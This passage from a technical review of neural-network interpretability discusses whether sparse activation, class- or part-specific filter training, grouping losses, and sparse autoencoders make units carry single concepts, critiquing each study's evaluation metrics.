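Kasioumis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of interpretability and use the size of an explanation as a stand-in. They also show pictures of individual filters, including one that responded to trees, roads and cyclists before the extra training and only to trees afterwards. Another went from traffic signs and trees to traffic signs alone. Changes like these would make the rules meaningful, but the examples are hand-picked. Scoring all 512 filters with a method such as Network Dissection would show how common such changes are.

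Elite BackProp is still used as a step in rule extraction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes its role in NeSyFOLD, a system whose rules have the form "bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow but no sink". Such a rule depends on correct labels for the filters. If the "pillow" filter also responds to clouds, the rule is partly wrong even though it is still short.

### Sparser activity without a sparsity penalty

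Activity can also become sparser when nothing in the training asks for it. Park and colleagues added lateral connections to a small convolutional network, which means that a layer's filters receive one another's output as well as the image. The layer computes its output repeatedly:

output(t) = ReLU(W · (input + output(t − 1)))

where "input" is the layer's response to the image and W holds the lateral weights, which are the same in every loop.

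This can silence weaker units. Suppose two units receive inputs of 3 and 2, and each unit's output is its own total input minus half of the other's. The first pass gives outputs of (3 − 1, 2 − 1.5) = (2, 0.5). Adding these to the original inputs gives totals of (5, 2.5). The second pass then raises the stronger unit's output to 5 − 1.25 = 3.75 and reduces the weaker unit's to 2.5 − 2.5 = 0.

The trained networks' activity became sparser with more loops, although the loss did not penalize activations. The loss did penalize the sum of the absolute weights, but this applied to the ordinary network too, so it can't by itself explain why sparsity rose from one loop to the next.

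Accuracy also improved with the same number of weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it rose from 50.0% for the ordinary network to 58.6% with five loops. Extra loops also work like extra layers, as Park and colleagues note, so the improvement may not be due to sparsity. They compared the connections with those in the visual cortex but didn't test which concepts the filters respond to, so the experiment is evidence about how sparsity arises, not about interpretability.

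### Softmax linear units

An early attempt to use competition in language models came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the feed-forward layers with

xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

The fraction is the softmax, which gives each neuron a share of 1 that grows steeply with its input. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), so the weaker neurons' outputs fall nearly to zero. A concept that uses one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps most of its strength, while one spread evenly over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to ¼ in each. Researchers hoped this would make the network more likely to represent each concept with its own neuron.

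The change made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a layer's activations and divides the result by their standard deviation.

They then ran a blind test with 60 neurons from each model. For each neuron, evaluators spent one or two minutes reading passages that activated it strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which chance could easily produce.

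Competition doesn't explain the whole gain. In a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the usual activation function, the share was about halfway between those of the other two models.

Layer normalisation also lets the network bypass the competition. Suppose one concept produces inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) and another produces (1, 1, 0, 0). The softmax linear unit turns these into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so the second looks negligible. Layer normalisation then turns them into about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which have the same overall strength. The evaluators saw only the values before layer normalisation.

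Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models hid concepts in this way. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, weak activations were much more often unrelated to these words. The check was informal and covered one neuron, but it is consistent with normalisation having restored performance.

In a later note, they became more pessimistic about the evaluation itself, because strong activations can have a single meaning even when weaker ones don't. This is more likely when researchers design a network to make its strong activations easy to interpret. The same group then turned to sparse autoencoders, and Bricken and colleagues examined weak activations as well as strong ones.

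### Language models with k active units

k-winners-take-all is stricter than a softmax, because the losers are exactly zero. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied it to the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. All but the last two layers could pass on only 64 nonzero numbers out of 1,024 or 2,048. To make training easier, they phased in the restriction over the first fifth of the training steps.

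They describe the loss of performance as small, but their results for the 24-layer models show a larger loss. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 9.33, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 9.33 equally likely tokens.

| Test | Dense, width 1,024 | Dense, width 2,048 | TopK, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 11.76 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
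| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 31.6% | 38.8% | 35.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 56.3% | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 32.1% | 37.5% | 27.9% |

The sparse model has about the same perplexity as a dense model half as wide. But its accuracy on ARC-Easy is far below that of either dense model, and not much above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Perplexity alone would therefore understate how much performance is lost with sparsity.

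Takahashi and colleagues used two measures of what the units respond to. *Token entropy* is low if a unit's activity is concentrated on a few tokens. In the early layers it was between 9.3 and 9.5 in the dense models and between 6 and 7 in the sparse ones. *Semantic entropy* is supposed to be low if the tokens that activate a unit are related in meaning. It fell from about 4.3 in the dense models to between 3.0 and 3.7 in the sparse ones.

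The second score is weaker evidence than its name suggests. It sorts the similarities between pairs of tokens into narrow bins and uses entropy to measure how widely they spread. Tokens that are all equally unrelated would therefore score low, just like tokens that are all closely related. A unit with fewer tokens also has fewer pairs to spread over the bins, so greater selectivity can lower the score even if the remaining tokens have nothing in common.

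Changing a unit's activation provides more direct evidence. Takahashi and colleagues chose units with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand and increased their activations while the model continued "Once upon a time". Increasing a "number" unit produced a string of number words, and increasing a "science" unit produced a story about scientists. Increasing the "work" unit produced text about a power plant and engines, which fits physical work better than employment. These units clearly affect the output in ways related to their labels, but the evidence is four selected examples, and some of the text is barely coherent.

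Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) provide a better test in *Sparse Transformer*. They restricted the feed-forward neurons instead of the hidden state, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active on a token. They trained the five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

In a detection test on 100 random neurons per model, a language model used a written description of each neuron to try to pick out the 10 of 20 passages that activated it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for a dense model of the same width and 0.605 for a narrower dense model with the same loss. The sparse model and the wider dense model have the same number of neurons, so width alone can't explain the difference between their scores.

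Part of the gap may still come from the test. Near misses, meaning inactive passages that resemble the active ones, are probably rarest for the sparse model, whose average neuron is active on only about one token in a thousand. A test that deliberately included near misses would be more informative.

The price of this sparsity is width. The sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match the loss of a dense model with 1,024. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted a formula to their losses:

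loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, and K is the number that can be active. According to the formula, going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. Very wide and sparse layers also had more dead neurons. The share was 3.5% in the main model, but 22.9% in a model twice as wide with the same eight active neurons.

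These layers still have to calculate every neuron's activation to find the eight strongest. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) avoids this with a small gating network that chooses eight neurons at a time from a large pool, so the model runs only those. With equal training compute, these language models reached perplexities competitive with those of dense and mixture-of-experts models. Sparsity can therefore be worthwhile for a given amount of computation even if it worsens performance at a fixed width.

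In a small model trained on TinyStories, Schug also compared the sets of neurons that the gating network selected for different tokens. Different names tended to activate similar sets, as did different pronouns, punctuation marks and forms of "to be". These are clusters of inputs, so they don't show what any single neuron responds to.

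## What happens when a network is trained to group or specialise its filters?

A sparsity penalty limits how many filters respond to an image, but it usually does not control what they respond to. Other training methods push each filter towards one object part or class, push groups of filters towards a shared concept, or arrange filters so that neighbours are alike. Most of these methods change the filters as intended. It is harder to tell whether they make the network easier to interpret, because several of the tests measure nearly the same thing as the training loss.

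### One filter, one part

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained filters to respond to a single object part, such as an animal's head, without using any labels for parts. Their loss compares each feature map with a set of templates, one for every position where the part could be. Apart from a constant factor, the template's value at a position d steps from the part is

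t = max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

where n is the width of the map and steps are horizontal or vertical. If the part is in the middle of a 3 × 3 map, the template has 1 in the centre, −⅓ at the four sides and −1 in the corners. The fit is the sum of the products of map and template. A map with a single 9 in the centre scores 9, and an additional 6 in one corner lowers the score to 3. The loss therefore favours one compact peak.

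Another template, with −1 everywhere, represents images that don't contain the part. A feature map with no activity scores 0 against this template, and any activity lowers the score. The method assigns each filter to the class whose images activate it most, then trains the filter to match a peak template on images of that class and the negative template on all others. Separately from the loss, a mask multiplies each feature map by the template centred on the map's strongest value and sets any negative results to zero. The mask stays in place after training.

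This design assumes that each image shows one main object and that classes don't share parts, so a filter for eyes, for instance, can't serve both the dog and cat classes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the filters on photographs of six animals with outlined parts. A filter's score is the share of images on which its marked region has an IoU above 0.2 with its best-matching part. The average score rose from 0.495 to 0.770 in VGG-16 and from 0.348 to 0.654 in AlexNet. But they measured the new filters after the mask, which had cut each map to one compact region. A compact region is more likely to match a head than scattered activity is, so the mask could raise the score even if the filter had learned nothing new.

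A second test uses only the position of the peak. If a filter always responds to the shoulder, its distance from the head should vary little between animals. Location instability is the standard deviation of such distances, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. In a longer study, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, also trained networks with the mask but without the loss, and networks with an extra ordinary layer, since their method adds a layer:

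| Network | Original | Extra ordinary layer | Mask only | Mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

The filters became more stable, but on these data the mask accounts for practically all of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues report that the loss did lower instability in the first of their two specialised layers. It also raised "semantic purity", the share of a filter's activity that falls inside the positive part of its template, from 0.370 to 0.566 in VGG-16. Since the loss trains filters to fit that template, the higher purity confirms that training worked but adds little evidence about meaning.

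People labelled 75% of the filters in the horse network "torso" and 56% of those in the cat network "eye". Specialising filters one at a time can therefore produce many filters for the same part and leave other parts without any.

With specialised filters, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4% when it only had to tell one animal from other images, but rose from 89.7% to 91.6% when it had to choose between six animals. The specialised network had an extra layer, which may explain some of the gain.

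### One filter, one class

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, specialised filters by class instead of by part. They gave each filter in the last convolutional layer a gate for every class, with a value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the filter's activation. If three filters have activations of (5, 4, 3) on a dog and their gates for "dog" are (1, 0, 0.2), the gated activations are (5, 0, 0.6).

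The network has to classify images both with and without the gates. The training loss is

standard error + λ₁ · error with gates + λ₂ · penalty on the gates

where the penalty applies once the gates add up to more than a set limit. Every filter must have a gate of 1 for at least one class, so the penalty can't close a filter off completely. Training learns the gates along with the weights and alternates between the two modes. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the data in three used the gates. The gates need the correct label, so the finished network runs without them.

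On CIFAR-10, the gates became as sparse as the rules allow, with one class per filter. Accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 91.7% for ordinary training. On ImageNet, the method lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 67.8%.

Liang and colleagues scored specialisation by the mutual information between a filter's activation and its best class, which rose from 0.112 to 0.160 on CIFAR-10. This score is again close to what the loss optimises, so a removal test is more informative. When they removed the filters assigned to planes, the network could no longer recognise planes, whereas an ordinary network still could without the 10% of its filters most active on planes. The assigned filters therefore carry information that the rest of the layer can't replace.

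The filters also located objects better, even though training used no object outlines. In a network trained on animal photographs, the average IoU between a single filter's active region and the cat in the image rose from 0.38 to 0.47.

However, a class is a coarse concept. A "plane" filter might respond to wings, engines or the sky, and any of these would satisfy the gate. Shen and colleagues criticise class-specific filters in general for this, and designed their own method to find parts and regions instead.

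### Groups fixed in advance

The Concept Group Learning method of Varshneya and colleagues divides each layer's filters into equal groups before training and adds three terms to the usual loss. The grouping doesn't require part labels or class labels.

The group activation loss is the soft version of 1 − IoU described earlier, calculated for random pairs of filters in the same group. It is low when the two filters are active in the same places.

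The spatial loss measures how far a filter's activity lies from its own centre:

L = Σⱼ ψⱼ · |j − c| / Σⱼ ψⱼ

where ψⱼ is the filter's degree of activity at position j, and c is the average position weighted by activity. A filter that is equally active at positions 1 and 9 of a row has its centre at 5 and a loss of 4. If it is active at positions 4 and 6 instead, the loss is 1. This discourages a filter from covering a car on one side of the image and a house on the other.

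The block norm replaces weight decay, the standard penalty on the sum of squared weights. It takes the square root of that sum for each group and adds up the roots. Suppose the squared weights sum to 9 in one group and 16 in another. The weight decay penalty is 9 + 16 = 25, the same as if the sums were 25 and 0. The block norm is 3 + 4 = 7 in the first case and 5 + 0 = 5 in the second, so it favours a few strong groups over many weak ones. This is meant to stop several groups from learning the same concept.

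Varshneya and colleagues first tested the method on the synthetic shapes. The network was trained only to detect whether an image contained a square, a task that didn't require it to learn colours or other shapes. With weight decay, its second layer had detectors for 10 of the 15 concepts: the three colours and seven of the nine colour–shape combinations, but no shape on its own. With all three terms, it had detectors for 14, including two of the three shapes and all nine combinations. When the labels listed every combination of colours and shapes in the image, the network recovered the concepts well with or without the extra terms, so the method helped most when the task didn't require the concepts.

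For photographs, they counted unique detectors in each layer and added up the counts:

| Network and training images | Weight decay | Block norm only | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places365 (scenes) | 130 | 173 | 185 |
| AlexNet with batch normalisation, Places365 | 148 | 157 | 166 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 136 | 137 | 141 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 315 | – | 332 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 259 | – | 266 |

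The largest gain is 55 detectors, and the block norm alone produced 43 of them. This term makes some groups stronger than others but doesn't push the filters in a group to respond to the same thing. The weight-decay networks were also pretrained networks from public collections, while Varshneya and colleagues trained the others themselves, so other differences in training could account for part of a gain as small as five or seven detectors.

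The count of unique detectors is also a poor test of grouping. If every group in a layer had exactly one concept, the layer could have no more unique detectors than groups, so a rising count might even mean that filters in the same group had learned different concepts. The result is good evidence that the layers contain more nameable concepts, but testing whether filters in a group share a concept would require comparing the labels within each group, as purity or the adjusted Rand index does.

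The drop in accuracy was small. It was largest for VGG-16 on ImageNet, which fell from 71.8% to 70.6%, while VGG-16 on Places365 stayed at 54.9%.

### Groups learned during training

Fixing the groups in advance requires guessing how many filters each concept needs. Shen and colleagues fix only the number of groups in their compositional networks, and learn which filters belong to each during training. For each group, they divide the similarity among its filters by the similarity between those filters and all filters in the layer. They train the network to increase the sum of these ratios.

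The similarity between two filters is their correlation plus 1, and each filter's similarity to itself, which is 2, is included. In a layer with two groups of two filters and a correlation of 0.6 within each group, the similarities within a group add up to 2 + 2 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 7.2. If filters in different groups are uncorrelated, each of the four similarities between the groups is 1, and the ratio is 7.2/11.2 = 0.64. If their correlation is −0.5, the ratio rises to 7.2/9.2 = 0.78. The loss therefore rewards groups for being active in different places, as well as filters for agreeing within a group.

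Training alternates between two steps. It adjusts the weights to raise the ratios while keeping the groups fixed. After each pass through the images, it keeps the weights fixed and uses spectral clustering to find the best groups. For networks that recognise several classes, a further term encourages each group to be active on only a few of them.

Shen and colleagues argued that existing tests didn't suit their filters, and proposed two new ones. *Inconsistency* is the entropy of a filter's marked area over labelled regions such as head, torso, legs and background. A filter with 90% of its marked area on heads and 10% on torsos has an inconsistency of 0.33, and an even split between the two gives 0.69. *Diversity* is the share of the image's pixels that at least 20% of the filters mark. They varied the threshold for marking pixels and compared networks at equal diversity. The compositional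 networks had lower inconsistency than both ordinary networks and those of Zhang and colleagues.

The definition of diversity favours grouped filters. Most of these networks had five groups, so an average-sized group contains 20% of the filters. If such a group marks the head, the head counts as covered. In an ordinary network, 100 filters might each mark a small, different piece of the animal, with no more than ten marking any one pixel, and none of the animal would count as covered. To reach the same diversity, the ordinary network needs a lower threshold, which makes its filters mark larger areas and probably makes them less consistent.

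On this test, ordinary filters were hardly more consistent than randomly shuffled feature maps. This is hard to reconcile with Network Dissection, where random mixtures of filters lost 80% of their unique detectors. One possible reason is that the inconsistency test uses only four or five coarse regions for most animals. A reliable fur detector would score badly because fur is on the head, torso and legs.

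The method's accuracy results are less favourable than its authors' tests, but the losses are modest. When VGG-16 was trained to recognise one animal, compositional training lowered its accuracy from 98.7% to 97.1%, still above the 95.4% for Zhang and colleagues' method. With six animals, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 87.5%, below the 91.6% for Zhang and colleagues' method.

### Neighbours that are alike

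Layout methods don't define groups at all. They give each filter a position and let groups form as patches of similar neighbours.

Weidler, Lehnen and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically Inspired Semantic Lateral Connectivity for Convolutional Neural Networks*, arranged the filters of a first convolutional layer in a ring and connected them to one another. The strength of a connection depends on the distance x between two filters:

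ω(x) = A · (1 − x²/σ²) · e^(−x²/2σ²)

where A sets the overall strength and σ the width. Researchers call this curve a Mexican hat because it has a peak in the middle and a dip on either side. With the best settings they found, the weights are 0.084 at one step, 0.045 at two, 0 at three, −0.032 at four and −0.044 at five. Each filter therefore excites its nearest neighbours and inhibits those slightly further away. The inputs to all the filters affect each other, but one matrix calculation gives the values at which they settle, so the network doesn't have to loop.

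On CIFAR-10, the fixed connections raised the accuracy of a small version of AlexNet from 84.9% to 85.5%, averaged over 90 runs. Purely excitatory connections raised it to 85.2%. The filters also became ordered, with similar filters next to each other. The mean squared difference between the weights of adjacent filters was 0.261, 34% lower than the 0.397 for all pairs. Without the connections, the two values were almost equal, at 0.230 and 0.231.

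These values also mean that adjacent filters in the ordered layer differed more than random pairs in the ordinary layer. The connections made all filters more distinct, but neighbours less so than others. The word "semantic" in the title refers to connections between different filters. First-layer filters mostly detect edges, so the experiment provides no evidence about groups of filters that detect objects such as wheels or dogs.

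In *Beyond topography*, Truong and Hasson compared two losses for a later, fully connected layer whose units lie on a grid. The weight-similarity loss is the average distance between the weights of adjacent units. The activation-similarity loss is 1 minus the correlation of their activations over a batch of images. In their largest experiment, they added a grid of 256 units to ResNet-34 and trained it on photographs from 100 classes. Accuracy stayed between 88.9% and 89.3% in all conditions. Moran's I, which measures how alike neighbours are, rose from about 0 to 0.2–0.3 with activation similarity and 0.40–0.72 with weight similarity.

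Training satisfied the activation loss by a shortcut that made almost all units strongly correlated, wherever they were on the grid. The effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which activity varies, fell from 53 to about 1. It returned to between 44 and 49 when Truong and Hasson rescaled the activations so that every image had the same overall strength. The units had mostly come to vary in strength together, all responding more strongly to some images and more weakly to others. Clustering by correlation would put these units in one large group, even though they share no concept.

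### Why grouping can reduce sparsity

Both losses also made activity less sparse. *Beyond topography* measures sparsity as the share of test images on which a unit outputs zero after the ReLU, averaged over units. The share was about 35% in the ordinary ResNet-34 layer and about 18% or less with either loss. On an average image, the number of active units rose from about 166 of 256 to about 210 or more. The share of zeros also fell in smaller networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10, and it was always lowest with weight similarity.

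The share of zeros doesn't measure how strong activations are, so the result shows that units output zero less often, but not that activity has become more evenly spread among them.

Grouping reduces sparsity when each unit also has to respond to more concepts. Making units more similar isn't enough on its own. If two units each output zero on 35% of images, making one a copy of the other leaves the share of zeros at 35%. But suppose a layer has 100 units for 100 unrelated concepts, and each concept appears in 1% of images. With one unit per concept, each unit is inactive on 99% of images. If the units instead form ten groups of identical units, each group must respond to ten concepts for the layer to cover all 100. Each group is then active on 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of images, and the average number of active units rises from 1 to 9.6. The layer could also keep ten concepts and drop the other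 90, which would preserve sparsity but lose information.

Making neighbouring units' weights more similar can directly reduce activity sparsity. Suppose one unit's sum before the ReLU is 4 on dogs and −2 on cars, and its neighbour's is −2 on dogs and 4 on cars. After the ReLU, two of the four values are zero. If the loss pulls each unit's weights 40% of the way towards its neighbour's, the first unit's sums become 1.6 on dogs and 0.4 on cars, and the second's become 0.4 and 1.6. Each unit still responds more strongly to the same class as before, but none of the four values is zero after the ReLU.

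Under activation similarity, the zeros probably disappear because the units' activations rise and fall together. If four units have activations of (10, 12, 9, 11) on a dog and (20, 23, 19, 21) on a car, all four are higher for the car and none is zero. The network can still tell the classes apart by small deviations from the common pattern. Truong and Hasson don't test why the zeros disappear, so these explanations are inferences from how the losses work.

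Class-wise methods avoid the problem because they also train filters to stay inactive on the wrong classes. Zhang and colleagues' negative template penalises any activity on the wrong class, and Elite BackProp penalises filters outside a class's elite. Liang and colleagues' gates have a similar effect. In one experiment, they fixed the gates so that each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had six filters of its own and all classes shared four more. Filters for the same class ended up with similar weights, while those for different classes were almost unrelated. If the class-specific filters responded only to their own class, an image would activate at most 10 of the 64 filters, making the layer both grouped and sparse.

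Liang and colleagues, though, reported the sparsity of the gates, which are absent when the finished network runs, and didn't count active filters. Elite BackProp provides the direct evidence, since it made activity much sparser while tying filters to classes.

Inhibition can have the same effect in a layout. With Weidler and colleagues' weights, a filter whose input is 10 adds 0.84 to its immediate neighbour, enough to lift a neighbour at −0.5 above zero. Three such filters, at four, five and six steps from another filter, together subtract about 1.2 from it, enough to silence it if it is at 1. On two sample patterns of activity, purely excitatory connections smoothed the peaks and raised activity, while the Mexican hat sharpened the peaks. Weidler and colleagues didn't measure sparsity in the trained networks, so whether the inhibition outweighs the excitation overall remains open.

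### Does specialisation make networks worse?

Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised the more basic objection that networks may work better without specialised units. If so, training for specialisation makes them worse, and studying such units may reveal little about how networks work. They added the average class selectivity index of all convolutional filters to the loss, multiplied by a factor that could be set to reward or penalise selectivity.

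In ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, penalising selectivity lowered the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At an index of 0.12, accuracy was still no worse than without the penalty. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity to almost zero lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Even the weakest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy, and the strongest reduced it to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet.

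They checked two other explanations. Selectivity might have shifted from single filters into combinations of filters, but even the most selective combinations they could find became less selective. The harm from high selectivity might also have come from sparse activity, since a filter that is nearly always inactive can easily get a high index. But most filters were still active on at least 80% of images when accuracy had clearly fallen. A filter can be highly selective without being sparse, since one that gives 19 on one class and 1 on all others has an index of 0.9 and is never inactive.

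The main reply is that class selectivity differs from grouping by concept. If a colour is equally common in every class, a filter that detects it perfectly has a selectivity index close to 0. Penalising selectivity might therefore have encouraged filters that are quite easy to read, for colours and textures that most classes share. But the penalty also works against filters for parts that only a few classes share. A wheel filter that responds equally to three classes out of ten and to nothing else has an index of 0.64, well above the average in either ordinary network. The penalty might also have produced filters that nobody could name. Leavitt and Morcos measured accuracy and selectivity but didn't match filters to concepts, so their results don't show whether the filters became easier or harder to read.

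The objection is stronger against methods that tie each filter to a class, but even these don't always reduce accuracy. Liang and colleagues also trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and their gates made filters more class-specific without lowering accuracy. This may be partly because they constrained only the last convolutional layer, where the network is about to classify the image anyway. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Leavitt and Morcos's results were similar when they changed selectivity only in the last three layers. The form of the constraint may also matter. The gates require a class's own filters to be sufficient for recognising it, whereas the selectivity term keeps pushing every filter towards a higher selectivity index, whether or not that helps with classification.

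## Does a sparsely active unit carry a single concept?

A unit that is active on only 1% of inputs may still respond to two concepts, such as cats and cars. Suppose a filter has an activation of 8 on 100 of 10,000 photographs and 0 on the rest. Its share of zeros is 99% and its lifetime Gini index is 0.99, whether all 100 photographs show cats or 50 show cats and 50 show cars, because sparsity formulas don't use class labels. The class selectivity index does use them, but if the 10,000 photographs are divided equally among ten classes, the index is 1 in the first case and still 0.8 in the second.

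A rarely active neuron can still respond to far more than two concepts. A neuron that is active on 1% of a corpus of 10 billion tokens is active on 100 million of them. If each concept accounts for one token in 10,000 across the corpus, or 1 million tokens, the neuron could respond to a hundred concepts.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can have several meanings without superposition, although researchers have mostly attributed such neurons to it. Two neurons, for example, have room for two concepts, but if the network stores cats as (1, 1) and cars as (1, −1), the first neuron responds equally to both. A neuron that responds to cats and cars therefore doesn't prove that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons.

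### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image network InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that these things share no underlying feature and ended up on the same neuron by accident.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its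 most generous measure.

Such figures depend heavily on the test. A year earlier, about a third of the neurons in ordinary language models passed a test by Elhage and colleagues that used only strong activations.

Shone and Dunlap give two more reasons why the field moved on. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, so what a neuron adds in one layer might mean something else in a later one. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons.

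*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* adds evidence from AlexNet, where principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons. This is consistent with Network Dissection, where single filters did much better than random mixtures of them. Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most, so they can do better than neurons even though random mixtures do worse.

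### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

The main alternative to reading neurons was to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a layer's activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe its calculation in two steps, which in slightly simplified notation are

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where x is the layer's list of activations, fᵢ is the activation of element i, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The weights wᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ determine when the element is active. The direction dᵢ is what it adds to the reconstruction. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while keeping the fᵢ sparse, either with a penalty on their sum or by keeping only the k largest.

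Suppose neuron 1 is active for cats and cars, and neuron 2 only for cars, so a cat gives (1, 0) and a car gives (1, 1). An autoencoder could copy each neuron with one element, but a car would then activate both elements at 1, adding 2 to the sum of activations that training penalises. If one element instead has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the car alone with an activation of 1.41. The penalty favours this second solution because the sum is smaller. The other element can respond to cats alone by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1.

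The same arithmetic can merge concepts. If two concepts have perpendicular directions but always appear together, the sparsity penalty is 2 with separate elements and 1.41 with one combined element. The penalty therefore favors elements that match whatever occurs together in the data, which is often, but not necessarily, a concept people would name.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on image models with concept bottleneck models, which learn to predict human-labelled concepts, so each concept has a known direction. One measure, coverage, is how much of the labelled directions can be built by adding up the SAE's directions. Another, R², is how well the SAE's activations predict the concept scores.

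When Rocchi and colleagues let more elements be active at once, both scores rose, but the directions of single elements became less similar to those of labelled concepts. A very sparse SAE therefore had elements closer to single concepts but missed more of the concepts. They recommend an intermediate setting.

They also tested an SAE with random weights, and the result casts doubt on the coverage side of this trade-off. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, coverage was 0.17 for the trained SAE and 0.87 for the random one, probably because random directions are so widely spread that some combination of them comes close to almost anything. The trained SAE had the higher R², at 0.71 compared with 0.32. On a smaller dataset of bird photographs, the R² values were much closer, at 0.96 and 0.85, so even a random SAE can score well on R².

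### Polysemantic and duplicated elements

An SAE element has much the same structure as a feed-forward neuron, so rare activity doesn't guarantee a single meaning for it either. Zhang and Wang give the hypothetical example of an element that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If someone describes it as a "Socrates" element and tests that description on 100 random tokens, there is a 99% chance that none of them activates the element. In that case, a language model that predicts "inactive" every time scores perfectly, and the test doesn't reveal that the element also responds to Los Angeles.

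Their own test sorts inputs by how strongly they activate the element and takes one from each of the low, middle and high groups. A language model then ranks the three using only the description. Guessing gives a perfect ranking one time in six. The Los Angeles passages now appear among the high examples, and the model ranks them wrongly when given the description "Socrates".

Zhang and Wang applied this test to about 28,000 elements from more than 600 SAEs. They were most interested in dominant elements, those with the largest average share of the total activation. The language model perfectly ranked 61.8% of the triples for the most dominant quarter of elements and 64.1% for the rest.

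That gap is small, and two of the seven SAE designs didn't show it. It was largest, at five to six percentage points, in two designs that keep only the strongest activations. A low score can also mean that an element's one concept is hard to describe, but the gap remained when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions. They also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, and the dominant elements were again less likely to correspond to a single concept.

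More sparsity may not make a unit more likely to carry a single concept. In SAEs for the language model GPT-2 small, sparser versions tended to have more dominant elements in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design. Zhang and Wang therefore ask whether a stronger sparsity constraint splits concepts more finely, or mostly suppresses weak elements and increases reliance on a few strong ones.

Dominant elements were also more often near-copies of others. Zhang and Wang counted two elements as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions dᵢ was above 0.7. In the median SAE, a dominant element had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active element.

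Redundant elements needn't be active at the same time. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one element responded to "the" and another mainly to possessive words such as "whose". They were active on 316 and 57 tokens in the sample, but together on only 7. Their directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the same test word more likely, by similar amounts. Zhang and Wang call this *feature sharding*. Each element looks specialised if one reads only the inputs that activate it, but the two have nearly the same effect. Measuring how much that shared effect matters would require finding all the shards and adding them up.

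### Autoencoders on untrained networks

A description that predicts an element's activity well may still have little to do with what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights.

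For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 elements. To test each description, a language model used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the element. For the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction scores were often similar too.

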